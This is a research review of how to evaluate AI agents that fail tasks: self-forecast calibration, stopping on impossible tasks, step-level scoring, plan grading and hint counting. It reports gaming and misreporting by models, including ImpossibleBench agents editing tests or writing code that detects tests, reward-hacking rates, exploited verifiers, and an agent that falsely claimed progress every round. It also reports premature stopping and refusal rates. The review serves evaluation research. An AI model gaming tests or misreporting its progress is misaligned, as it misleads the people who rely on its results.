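Training can correct a model's overall level of confidence without teaching it which kinds of question it is worse at. Kim and Moon trained three models on their own past accuracy and tested them on categories held out of the training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Afterwards, their average forecasts were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. But they still identified the harder of two new categories only 48% to 68% of the time, and training on another model's results did about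 as well.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multi-step tasks. The model made six attempts at each task and stated its confidence at every step. Part of its reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss in task success.

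Hathidara then compared attempts at different tasks separately from attempts at the same task. The trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Combining the two comparisons into one AUROC can therefore be misleading. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. A formula that used only the step number and output length, not the model's confidence, reached 0.79 to 0.86.

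In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions and examined what the models learned. The correlation between forecast and accuracy was 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words, and 0.73 when the researchers read it from a trained component inside the model. The forecasts followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less familiar questions they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others.

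A model that consistently prefers the same wrong answer will forecast success. This is a particular weakness for all-fail tasks, where a shared misconception may be why every model fails. It is also hard to fix with more training, since new and difficult tasks will probably differ from anything the model has practised forecasting.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

**Mixing in tasks the model can pass** is the best-tested fix, since every AUROC in this section depends on it. Suppose a model passes 10 of 100 tasks. The "0%" script now scores 0.10, and a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09. A model that forecasts 50% on twenty tasks, including the ten it passes, and 0% on the rest scores 0.05. To beat the script by more than 0.01, the model has to recognize some of its successes.

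The passable tasks should look about as hard as the others, or models can tell them apart by superficial features. Evaluators should also report how well other models' results predict the same passes and failures, as Kim and Moon did. This comparison is less useful at the capability frontier, because other models' results can't distinguish between tasks that every model has failed.

**Proper scoring rules** reward honest forecasts. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. The Brier score is strictly proper because, for a forecast f and a true probability p, its expected value is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. Mean absolute error is not proper because it makes 0% the best forecast for a task with a 30% chance of success.

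Hathidara tested six scoring rules in training, and all six, including the improper absolute-error rule, led to similar discrimination as measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so this comparison doesn't show that improper rules keep the probabilities calibrated. Proper rules also don't solve the problem of a test in which the model fails every task. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate, but in a set with no passes, a forecast of 0% always scores best. Training on such a set would teach a model to forecast 0% every time.

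**Forecasts of token use** can be checked even on failed attempts, because the amount of text a model reads and writes varies even when the result does not. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had eight models predict their own token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and the models consistently underestimated. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that the ranges models gave at the start of a task, which were meant to contain actual token use 90% of the time, contained it only 52.7% of the time.

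Token use separates models that all fail, but it may not reveal which is closest to success. In the SWE-bench study, the models' ranking by token use was much the same on the 100 tasks that all eight failed as on the 230 tasks that all eight passed. Heavy token use seems to be a trait of certain models more than a sign of progress.

Forecasts of another model's results make AUROC usable again if the other model passes some of the tasks. Researchers have tested such forecasts mainly to learn whether models have special insight into themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own correctness over models predicting another's. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), an apparent advantage largely disappeared when the models were compared with strong outside models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past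 behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do next. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a different model given the same records. A failing model's forecasts about a stronger one could therefore show how well it judges difficulty, but would show little about its own abilities.

**Forecasts of milestones**, the intermediate results on the way to finishing a task, come closest to showing how near a model is to success. None of the studies above tested them. A model could state its chance of reaching each milestone, and the evaluator could average the squared errors. If it forecasts 90%, 80%, 50% and 5% for four milestones and reaches the first two, it scores about 0.08. The script that always answers "0%" scores 0.5, even though the task as a whole is recorded as a failure in both cases. To serve as an early warning, such forecasts would also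 have to rise before a model first completes the task. Evaluators could check this by giving the same tasks to successive generations of models.

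## Deciding when to stop on tasks that cannot be done

Giving up is another process signal. Two models can both score zero on an impossible task even though one stops after a minute and explains the obstacle, while the other uses up its budget or fakes a result. Unlike a forecast, a decision to stop saves further work but gives up any remaining chance of success.

### A worked example

The basic rule is to continue while the chance that the next step succeeds, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of the step. Suppose a correct solution is worth $10, each step costs 50 cents, and the estimated chance that the task can be done at all is 50%. If it can be done, each step has a 20% chance of completing it. The first step therefore has a 10% chance of success and is worth $1 on average, twice what it costs.

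Every failed step is evidence that the task is impossible. After n failed steps, the probability that the task can be done is 0.8^n / (0.8^n + 1) by Bayes' rule, and the expected value of the next step is $2 times that probability.

| Failed steps so far | Chance that the task can be done | Average value of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $1.00 |
| 1 | 44.4% | $0.89 |
| 3 | 33.9% | $0.68 |
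| 4 | 29.1% | $0.58 |
| 5 | 24.7% | $0.49 |

The model should stop after five failures, or after nine if success were worth $20. An evaluator who wants to grade when the model stops therefore has to tell it what success is worth and what each step costs.

Looking one step ahead is enough here because each failure lowers the value of the next step. But on a task that needs ten steps of groundwork before anything can succeed, the same rule would make the model quit immediately. For such a task, the model has to weigh the resources a whole plan would use against the plan's chance of success.

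The next table compares the model's average earnings per task with those of two scripts that ignore the evidence.

| Policy | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stop after five failures | $5.04 | −$2.50 | $1.27 |
| Continue for up to 20 steps | $7.41 | −$10.00 | −$1.29 |

If a test contains only impossible tasks, a script that always stops immediately gets a perfect score, as does one that always forecasts a 0% chance of success. Each impossible task should therefore be paired with a version that is as similar as possible but that the model can complete. Suppose one model stops on 90% of the impossible tasks and 60% of the feasible ones, while another stops on 70% and 10%. The second model is much better at telling the two kinds apart, even though the first scores higher on the impossible tasks alone.

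### Removing a tool that the task requires

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes FeasiGen, a method for turning possible tasks into impossible ones. The researchers started with 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks in which an agent has a fixed list of software tools, such as a payment service or a product search. Three strong models attempted the tasks. For each task that all three completed, the researchers removed from the list the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks.

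Two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. Most of the mistakes they identified were tasks that could still be completed with a substitute tool. In one case, FeasiGen had deleted a dictionary but left a search engine that could do the same job.

The prompt told each model to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply with STOP and name what was missing. It also prohibited workarounds. The false-continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the model did not stop.

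| Model | Success on original tasks | False-continue rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Faulty tasks can't explain these rates. Even if GPT-5.5 had continued on every task that was actually feasible, about 18% would remain. Runs that continued and failed also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

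The false-continue rates range much more widely than the success rates, so the test separates models of similar ability. But the two models that stopped most reliably also had the lowest success rates, and they may have been more likely to stop on any task. Cheng and colleagues don't give the separate rate that would settle this, which is how often models wrongly stopped on the original tasks.

The joint score is the share of all tasks, original and infeasible, that a model handles correctly. Averaged over the four benchmarks, a script that always answers STOP would score about 37%, against 47% to 61% for the models. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, the script would score 39.3% and beat every model, the best of which scored 37.1%. The models completed only 12% to 26% of the original τ-bench tasks, so the script would lose little by refusing them all. Pairing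 an infeasible task with its original puts the script at a disadvantage only if the model can complete the original.

The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it only planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the rate fell to 2.6%. Having to list the required tools before acting may well have revealed which ones were missing. But these pairs were tested only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that rejected every task would have had an error rate of 0%.

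### Flawed mathematics problems

A stricter test requires the model to say what is wrong with the problem. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) commissioned new problems from mathematicians and rejected some because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. They kept 99 of the rejected problems as a separate test. A model passes by pointing out that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It fails if it answers anyway or declines without addressing the mathematics.

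On average over three attempts, no model flagged as many as half of the flawed problems. GLM-5 flagged the most, at 49.5%, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5, 26.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% for Qwen3-235B. GLM-5 flagged 73.7% at least once in three attempts, so it flagged many problems in some attempts but not in others.

The models rank differently on mathematical ability. On 340 difficult but valid problems, GLM-5 came ninth of eleven with 9.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro came first with 30.4%. More computation helped models solve valid problems but did not reliably help them flag flawed ones. With more reasoning effort and a longer output limit, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of valid problems at least once in three attempts, up from 18.5%, but flagged 55.6% of flawed problems, down from 60.6%. That drop is only five problems, too few to show a real decline. Qwen3-235B improved on both tests with a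 longer limit, though it still flagged only 9.1% of flawed problems.

The valid problems are not closely matched to the flawed ones. A model that called every problem ill-posed might do well on the flawed set if the grader accepted a vague diagnosis, but it would fail all 340 valid problems, so the two scores should be considered together.

A model that reliably flagged flawed problems could also help benchmark designers find errors in their own benchmarks. Son and colleagues estimate that at most 5% of their collection has substantive errors. If that share applied to the 340 valid problems, up to 17 would be faulty, and most of those would probably be among the 124 that no model solved.

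### Cheating instead of stopping

A coding agent given an impossible task can trick the tests instead of stopping or failing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models do this. It uses a language model to edit the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a test might require the answer 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The prompt tells models to follow the description and, if the tests are flawed, to stop and explain the problem, so any pass counts as cheating.

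GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions of the SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting versions, but on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of shorter, single-function problems. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or created objects that compared as equal to anything.

The standard setup encouraged cheating by making agents take a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission. An agent that concluded the task was impossible had no way to end the run. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, which suggests that the agents were not asking for help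 indiscriminately.

Prompt wording had an even larger effect on the shorter problems. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting versions fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop if it found flawed tests.

However, a low cheating rate does not show that a model stops when it should. A model that keeps trying without cheating until its budget runs out scores 0%, and so does one too weak to find a way to cheat. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

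Later models still cheat when they can't succeed. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discourages cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5%.

### Tasks that are beyond one model

In all three of these tests, the task was impossible as specified, and the designers knew why. But an expert or a later model could complete many of the tasks that every current model fails. To stop correctly on such a task, a model has to recognize that the task is beyond its own ability. The evaluator has only a record of failures with a particular budget and scaffold to show that stopping was correct, because there is no defect in the task to cite.

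Some research suggests that signs of failure appear early in a model's reasoning. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied four open reasoning models on competition mathematics, counting confident phrases, such as "I think it's correct", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", as each model reasoned. Confident phrases outnumbered uncertain ones and became more common on questions that a model went on to solve, while uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones on the rest. For one model, the balance between the two strongly predicted whether it would succeed after only 2% of the reasoning.

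Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just after it had read the question but before it began reasoning. The classifier separated questions the model would solve from those it would not with 97% to 99% accuracy. Using these signals to stop attempts that were predicted to fail reduced token use by 63% to 94% and largely preserved the model's accuracy.

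They warn that the signals may partly reflect the difficulty of the question. The contests varied widely in difficulty, so a classifier could do well by recognizing questions from the harder ones. Recognizing difficulty is enough for deciding not to start a hard question, but deciding whether to abandon an attempt requires evidence about that attempt.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two coding tasks. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten runs and the second in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every run of the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten runs receive the same score.

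Published failure predictors often report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind such a figure were between different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, most of the apparent skill disappeared:

- For agents based on Llama 3 models, AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.
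- For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed near 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth.
- Across 17 models on another benchmark, it was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.
- Classifiers that read the internal states of two open models averaged about 0.51.

The last result suggests that the near-perfect separation Zhang and colleagues found came largely from differences between questions, though the models and tasks differed. The early signals in wording also need a further check, because a run's total length is unknown until it ends, so a monitor can't identify the 2% point during the run. One predictor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn about equally early. Li and colleagues found similarly weak early evidence on long research questions.

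Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets to find out how accurate a monitor must be for abandoning runs early to help. On their main set of tasks, it helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 to 0.93, while real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Choosing tasks by how often another model had solved them worked much better, completing up to 3.5 times as many tasks as attempting them in rotation.

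Like any AUROC, the within-task version is undefined on a task where every attempt fails. An evaluator can still observe whether the model recognizes that the task is too hard. If models judge difficulty in much the same way, as Moran and Whiting's results suggest, the model that stops most often may just be the most cautious.

### Stopping too early and too late

A model can also be wrong when it judges a task impossible. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) found that after two models first judged a goal impossible during long runs, they still achieved it later in 10.6% and 13.7% of cases, about half the rate in runs without such a judgement. The judgements were therefore some evidence that a run would fail, but they did not mark the limit of what the models could do.

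Models also stop early on ordinary tasks that nobody has called impossible. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6% of the shortest tasks and 8.1% of the longest. When it submitted an unsuccessful final answer on the longest tasks, it typically left 96.1% of its allowance unused. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on one document task after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using about a tenth of its permitted tool calls. An evaluator who saw only the failures might conclude that these models could not do the tasks, even though they had barely attempted them.

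Models often stop early because they mistakenly believe the work is finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested 17 models on long command-line tasks, attributes many voluntary early exits to models checking their own work poorly. Models can also be wrong about whether they are making progress. In a pilot experiment in Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its own reports gave it no reason to stop, but 56% of the rounds brought no improvement or made things worse.

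The opposite mistake is to keep working on a task after solving it. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked coding agents from their first edit and found that they often did this, and that some then broke a correct repair. A model that scores zero may therefore have found a solution and lost it. Evaluators can detect this by saving and grading intermediate versions.

### Capability, judgement or trained habit

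Much of this behaviour looks like habit. One run described in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ended after four turns and about 65 seconds, when the model Qwen3.7-Max had written a hypothesis but no code. It wrote that it was ready for the next instruction, although the task required it to complete the whole project on its own. Waiting for instructions is normal for a chat assistant, so the run doesn't show whether the model could have done the research.

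Training can change when an agent stops. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on example runs of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest runs gave up too soon, while those trained on the longest kept going too long. On one simple task, the agent trained at the 8K length setting succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of work. The one trained at 16K succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds. Eight attempts are too few to establish that the success rates differ, but the 16K agent's longer attempts fit the broader pattern.

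Cheng and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models generally continued less often on infeasible tasks, while the largest Llama 3.1 model continued more often than the next largest. Part of that increase occurred because the largest Llama model sometimes called no tools but offered partial answers or suggestions instead of explicitly refusing, which the scoring counted as continuing.

The evidence that stopping measures capability is weak, because the models that were best at stopping or flagging in FeasiGen and Soohak were among the less successful at solving problems. Some stopping does reflect judgement, however. A model has to understand a problem to name its flaw, and an agent that uses an exit on impossible tasks but rarely on solvable ones must be responding to something in the task.

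Changing the stakes would help show whether a model weighs its chance of success against the penalty for each further step or just stops out of habit. In the worked example, doubling the value of success should move the stopping point from five failures to nine, so a model that stops at the same point either way is probably following a habit. FeasiGen, Soohak and ImpossibleBench don't penalise each step, so they don't allow this comparison. Evaluators could run it even on tasks that every model fails, though it would show how sensibly a model uses its effort, not how close it is to a solution.

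## Scoring the steps of long AI research tasks

A research task can take an agent hours and many rounds of experiments, and a single pass-or-fail score at the end leaves out nearly all of that work. Step scores give credit for intermediate results, so they can rise long before a model completes a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same independent chance of completing each one, and it passes only if it completes all ten.

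| Chance of completing each step | Chance of passing the task |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a task that requires all ten steps, models that complete 30% and 50% of the steps on average would both almost always fail, but their step scores would differ by 20 points. Steps in real tasks are rarely equally difficult. If no model can complete one of the steps, a model can complete the other nine and still have no chance of passing.

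### Direction, execution and feedback

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving the training of a small model. Each task starts with a working but weak solution. A verifier scores later versions from 0 to 1, relative to that starting point and an expert's solution. Agents had 2 to 12 hours, attempted each task three times and saved a checkpoint after every round of changes.

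The researchers calculated three process scores from the verifier's results and the logs, with no model acting as judge.

**Direction**, which they call Solution Framing, measures how soon the agent finds a good solution. If h is the best verifier score so far, the direction score is

C1 = (average h over checkpoints 1–5 + average h over 6–10 + average h over 11–20) / 3

A run that ends early carries its last value forward. A run with a best score of 0.2 for the first five checkpoints, 0.5 for the next five and 0.8 for the last ten gets 0.5. A run that saves one solution worth 0.5 and stops also gets 0.5.

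**Execution** measures whether the agent's changes work. A checkpoint scores 0 if the code doesn't run or fails the task's correctness test. Otherwise it scores 1 if no builds failed along the way, 0.85 after one failed build, and progressively less after more, down to 0.5 after four or more. The execution score is the average over checkpoints.

**Feedback** (Feedback Control) is the average of retention and recovery, or retention alone if there was no drop. Retention is the final score divided by the best score in the run. For recovery, the agent earns credit for each drop of more than 0.01, equal to the fraction of the loss it regains divided by the number of checkpoints it takes, with a further reduction for extra trial and error in between. An agent that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, climbs back in two checkpoints and finishes at 0.8 gets at most 0.75. An agent that saves one solution worth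 0.3 and stops gets 1, because its final score is also its best and there was no drop.

The table gives the results for four of the models and the range for all seven.

| Model | Final score | Direction | Execution | Feedback | Scored checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 2.5 |
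| LongCat 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 | 5.4 |
| All seven | 0.502–0.739 | 0.473–0.612 | 0.880–0.967 | 0.772–0.928 | 2.5–16.0 |

The models' order only partly matches their order on final score. Opus has the highest final, direction and execution scores, but LongCat, which ranks sixth on final score, has the highest feedback score. The direction and final scores agree partly because both use the same verifier results.

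GPT-5.5 and Gemini have similar final scores and identical direction scores, but GPT-5.5 scores higher on execution and Gemini on feedback. Gemini's advantage on feedback is doubtful. It saved so few checkpoints that its results had little chance to get worse between them, and when they did, it earned only 32% of the possible recovery credit, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues give the same warning about short runs.

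Looking inside the runs was most informative for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came last with 0.502. The best solutions it reached during its runs averaged 0.623, so its low rank came partly from losing good solutions it had already found.

These measures give much less information on a task where every checkpoint scores zero. Direction is 0 for every model, and the feedback formula generally gives 1 because there are no earlier gains to lose. Only execution can still vary, since code may run without improving anything. Direction and feedback therefore need a verifier that already gives partial credit.

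### Partial credit on long terminal tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* has such a verifier for 46 command-line tasks, including repairing climate-data software and reproducing published experiments. The verifier inspects what the agent leaves behind and gives each subtask k a score r between 0 and 1. The task score is a weighted average, with weights w:

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

Ten of the 17 models complete no task perfectly. Even if a score of 0.95 counts as a pass, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 pass no tasks, but they average 0.25 and 0.10 in partial credit. Kimi scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on five tasks, including one score of 0.94. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.4 pass one task each and average 0.32 and 0.27. Grok 4.5 ranks first on both pass rate and average credit, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.74.

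Some of these gaps may be noise, because each model attempted each task once. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 across tasks, its average has a standard error of about 0.04. The gap between Kimi and Grok 4.20 would then probably be real, while the gap between GLM and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) expanded the benchmark to 77 tasks and doubled the time limit to three hours. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and has to write a program that behaves the same way on hidden cases. Models averaged 0.221 on these tasks under pass/fail scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. The researchers conclude that pass/fail scoring discards substantial progress. But giving credit for easy early stages would raise every model's score, so the size of the gap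 doesn't show how much information partial credit adds.

The 24 of 77 tasks that no model passed are more useful evidence, although every task has a reference solution with a perfect score. A pass rate would treat all 24 alike, but at least one model scored above 0.2 on 15 of them, and none did on the other nine.

### How well a model divides up a problem

An agent can also fail because it split the problem badly. In a good plan, the agent can do each step, the steps together solve the problem, and they come in a workable order. *StepBench* (2026) distinguishes between plans with missing steps, plans with wrong steps, and plans with correct steps in the wrong order.

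A plan can be logically sound and still include a step that the agent can't do. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this with a model that adds seven-digit numbers. One plan used six-digit and one-digit additions, which the researchers had trained the model to do. Another plan required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse following it than answering directly. How good a plan is therefore depends on which agent has to carry it out, and evaluators can grade it in three ways.

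**Checks computed from the run** compare the plan with what the agent did. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work freely. A program matched each planned step to the agent's actions and checked the order. On SWE-bench Verified, 12% to 25% of runs followed the whole plan in order, depending on the model. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the share was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven.

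Such checks are repeatable, but it's hard to say what they should match. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two human annotators, who scored only 0.35 against each other.

A person or a model can use a rubric to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. Oota and colleagues had a model rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. Across tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.181 and was often close to zero. Most average ratings were above 2.4, so the ratings may have been too high to separate good plans from bad ones. How an agent carried out its plan mattered much more. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 48% of tasks when it was free to depart from its plan and 84% when software made it work through a hierarchy of subgoals.

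**Execution by another agent** tests whether a plan is usable. *HybridFlow* (2025) grades planning models partly on how well other models perform using their plans. To compare two failing models, an evaluator could give both sets of plans to the same executor and run it without a plan as a baseline. The choice of executor affects the result, because a very strong one might repair a bad plan and a weak one might fail with a good plan. If no executor can pass the task, the evaluator has to compare partial credit instead.

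Planning is only one place where a long task can go wrong. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, studied failures on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop and arranged them in five levels:

1. Using tools correctly. One weak model entered the loyalty tier "gold" as a customer ID.
2. Planning, such as looking up a product's ID before searching for its orders.
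3. Adapting when something unexpected happens. Several models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the brand, which the database spelled "VortexLabs".
4. Staying grounded in the facts, such as the current date.
5. Common sense. GPT-5 read a customer's statement of the name on their account as a request to change it.

Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two. This suggests a way to compare models that fail the same task, but Ritchie and colleagues had not yet counted the failures at each level. The order of the work partly explains the pattern, because a model that can't call a tool rarely gets far enough to show poor common sense.

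Few benchmarks grade such abilities separately. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots. Only five explicitly tested whether an agent could anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three explicitly tested whether it could verify the outcome.

### Counting the hints a model needs

Evaluators can also help a failing model in stages. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of hacking challenges, does this by breaking tasks into a series of questions. It scores whether the model solves the challenge alone, whether it solves it with the questions as guidance, and what share of the questions it answers correctly. Later questions can give away earlier answers, which is part of how the guidance helps. In one example, GPT-4o failed to name the file with a security flaw but correctly answered the next question,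 which contained the file's name.

Smaller questions can keep a benchmark informative for longer. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best systems now solve more than 80% of a set of 33 whole Cybench challenges, while the strongest reference model answers 56.1% of the 171 guided questions. But models get three long attempts at each whole challenge and only one short attempt at each question, so part of the gap comes from the tighter limits.

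An evaluator could compare models by adapting the hint experiment that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues proposed for unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks. Suppose two models both fail a task unaided, and the task has five hints. The evaluator adds the hints one at a time and gives each model ten fresh attempts at every hint level.

| Hints given | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
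| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

If a model has to pass at least half the time, model A needs one hint and model B needs five. Each hint effectively creates an easier version of the task, and some versions have pass rates near 50%, where an attempt gives the most information. Repeated attempts are important because a model with a 10% chance of passing unaided would pass at least once in six single attempts about 47% of the time, even if the hints did nothing.

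The count ranks the two models on this task, but it doesn't mean B is five times further from success. The first hint may supply the one fact A lacked, and the fifth may give away the solution. Giving each hint on its own would help show how much it contributes.

Recent studies confirm that hints differ greatly in value. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulation in which an agent has to arrange lamp production, a single hint raised one model's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. The hint covered where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well.

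*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 19 tasks, with and without several kinds of hint. In each task, an agent tries to reproduce the next record in a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With a pseudocode outline of the change, o3-mini recovered about 40%. But under one search method, its recovery fell from 40% to 24% when it also received a text description and a short paper.

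More help can make a model do worse, which a simple count of hints doesn't account for. When *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents the reference solution, scores rose on tasks that required exploration but fell on data preparation tasks, apparently because the agents couldn't implement the solution correctly. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), hints made a Qwen3 model stop checking its assumptions against a database.

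*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recommends judging hints by what they disclose as well as by how much they raise scores. Its hints give the names that hidden tests expect. Such a hint would have made the `get_annotation` task in SWE-bench Verified fair without revealing how to fix the bug, so a model that needs one is not necessarily weak.

None of these studies counts the hints a model needs. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, also suggests using the number of hints needed to measure difficulty.

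### Gaming step scores, and their link to later success

According to the same proposal, agents may not follow the checkpoints a designer expects. A model that finds a shortcut can solve a task and still lose credit for the steps it skipped. Evaluators can reduce this problem by grading results instead of actions, as both versions of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench do, and by giving full credit to any valid final solution. An unusual but promising approach may still score low if the attempt fails, because there is no valid final solution to credit.

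Developers can also train models on step scores. *T1* (2026) describes an agent whose training reward depended on how many checks its work passed. Its pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, so the training also helped it complete whole tasks. The agent scored 27.9% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, matching Gemini 3.1 Pro. This score is probably average partial credit, because Gemini passed only 4.3% of those tasks. An agent trained this way may earn more partial credit than other agents that finish equally many tasks, so evaluators should report both average partial credit and pass rate.

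Step scores are also only as reliable as the verifier. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to each task and found that 16 of the 252 exploited a weakness in the evaluation. In another experiment, Gemini stored the result of a calculation during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed test. A cheat like this can earn high direction, execution and feedback scores without real progress.

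There is some evidence that weaknesses in the steps reduce final scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost good intermediate solutions. When it received lessons from one of its earlier runs, its average score on 19 other tasks rose by 0.093, and the number of runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. The lessons emphasized checking work and undoing harmful changes, but they also contained other advice, so better feedback control may not explain the whole gain.

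Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 tracks progress within a run by scoring the work every 30 minutes. Of 693 runs, 60 first reached a passing score after the 30-minute mark, and 38 did so after an hour. Partial progress therefore sometimes turns into success, but these counts don't show whether runs with more credit at 30 minutes were more likely to pass. Runs with more file editing and less repetition tended to score higher overall, but among 800 runs that used the full three hours and failed, these simpler signs of progress did not reliably indicate which had got further.

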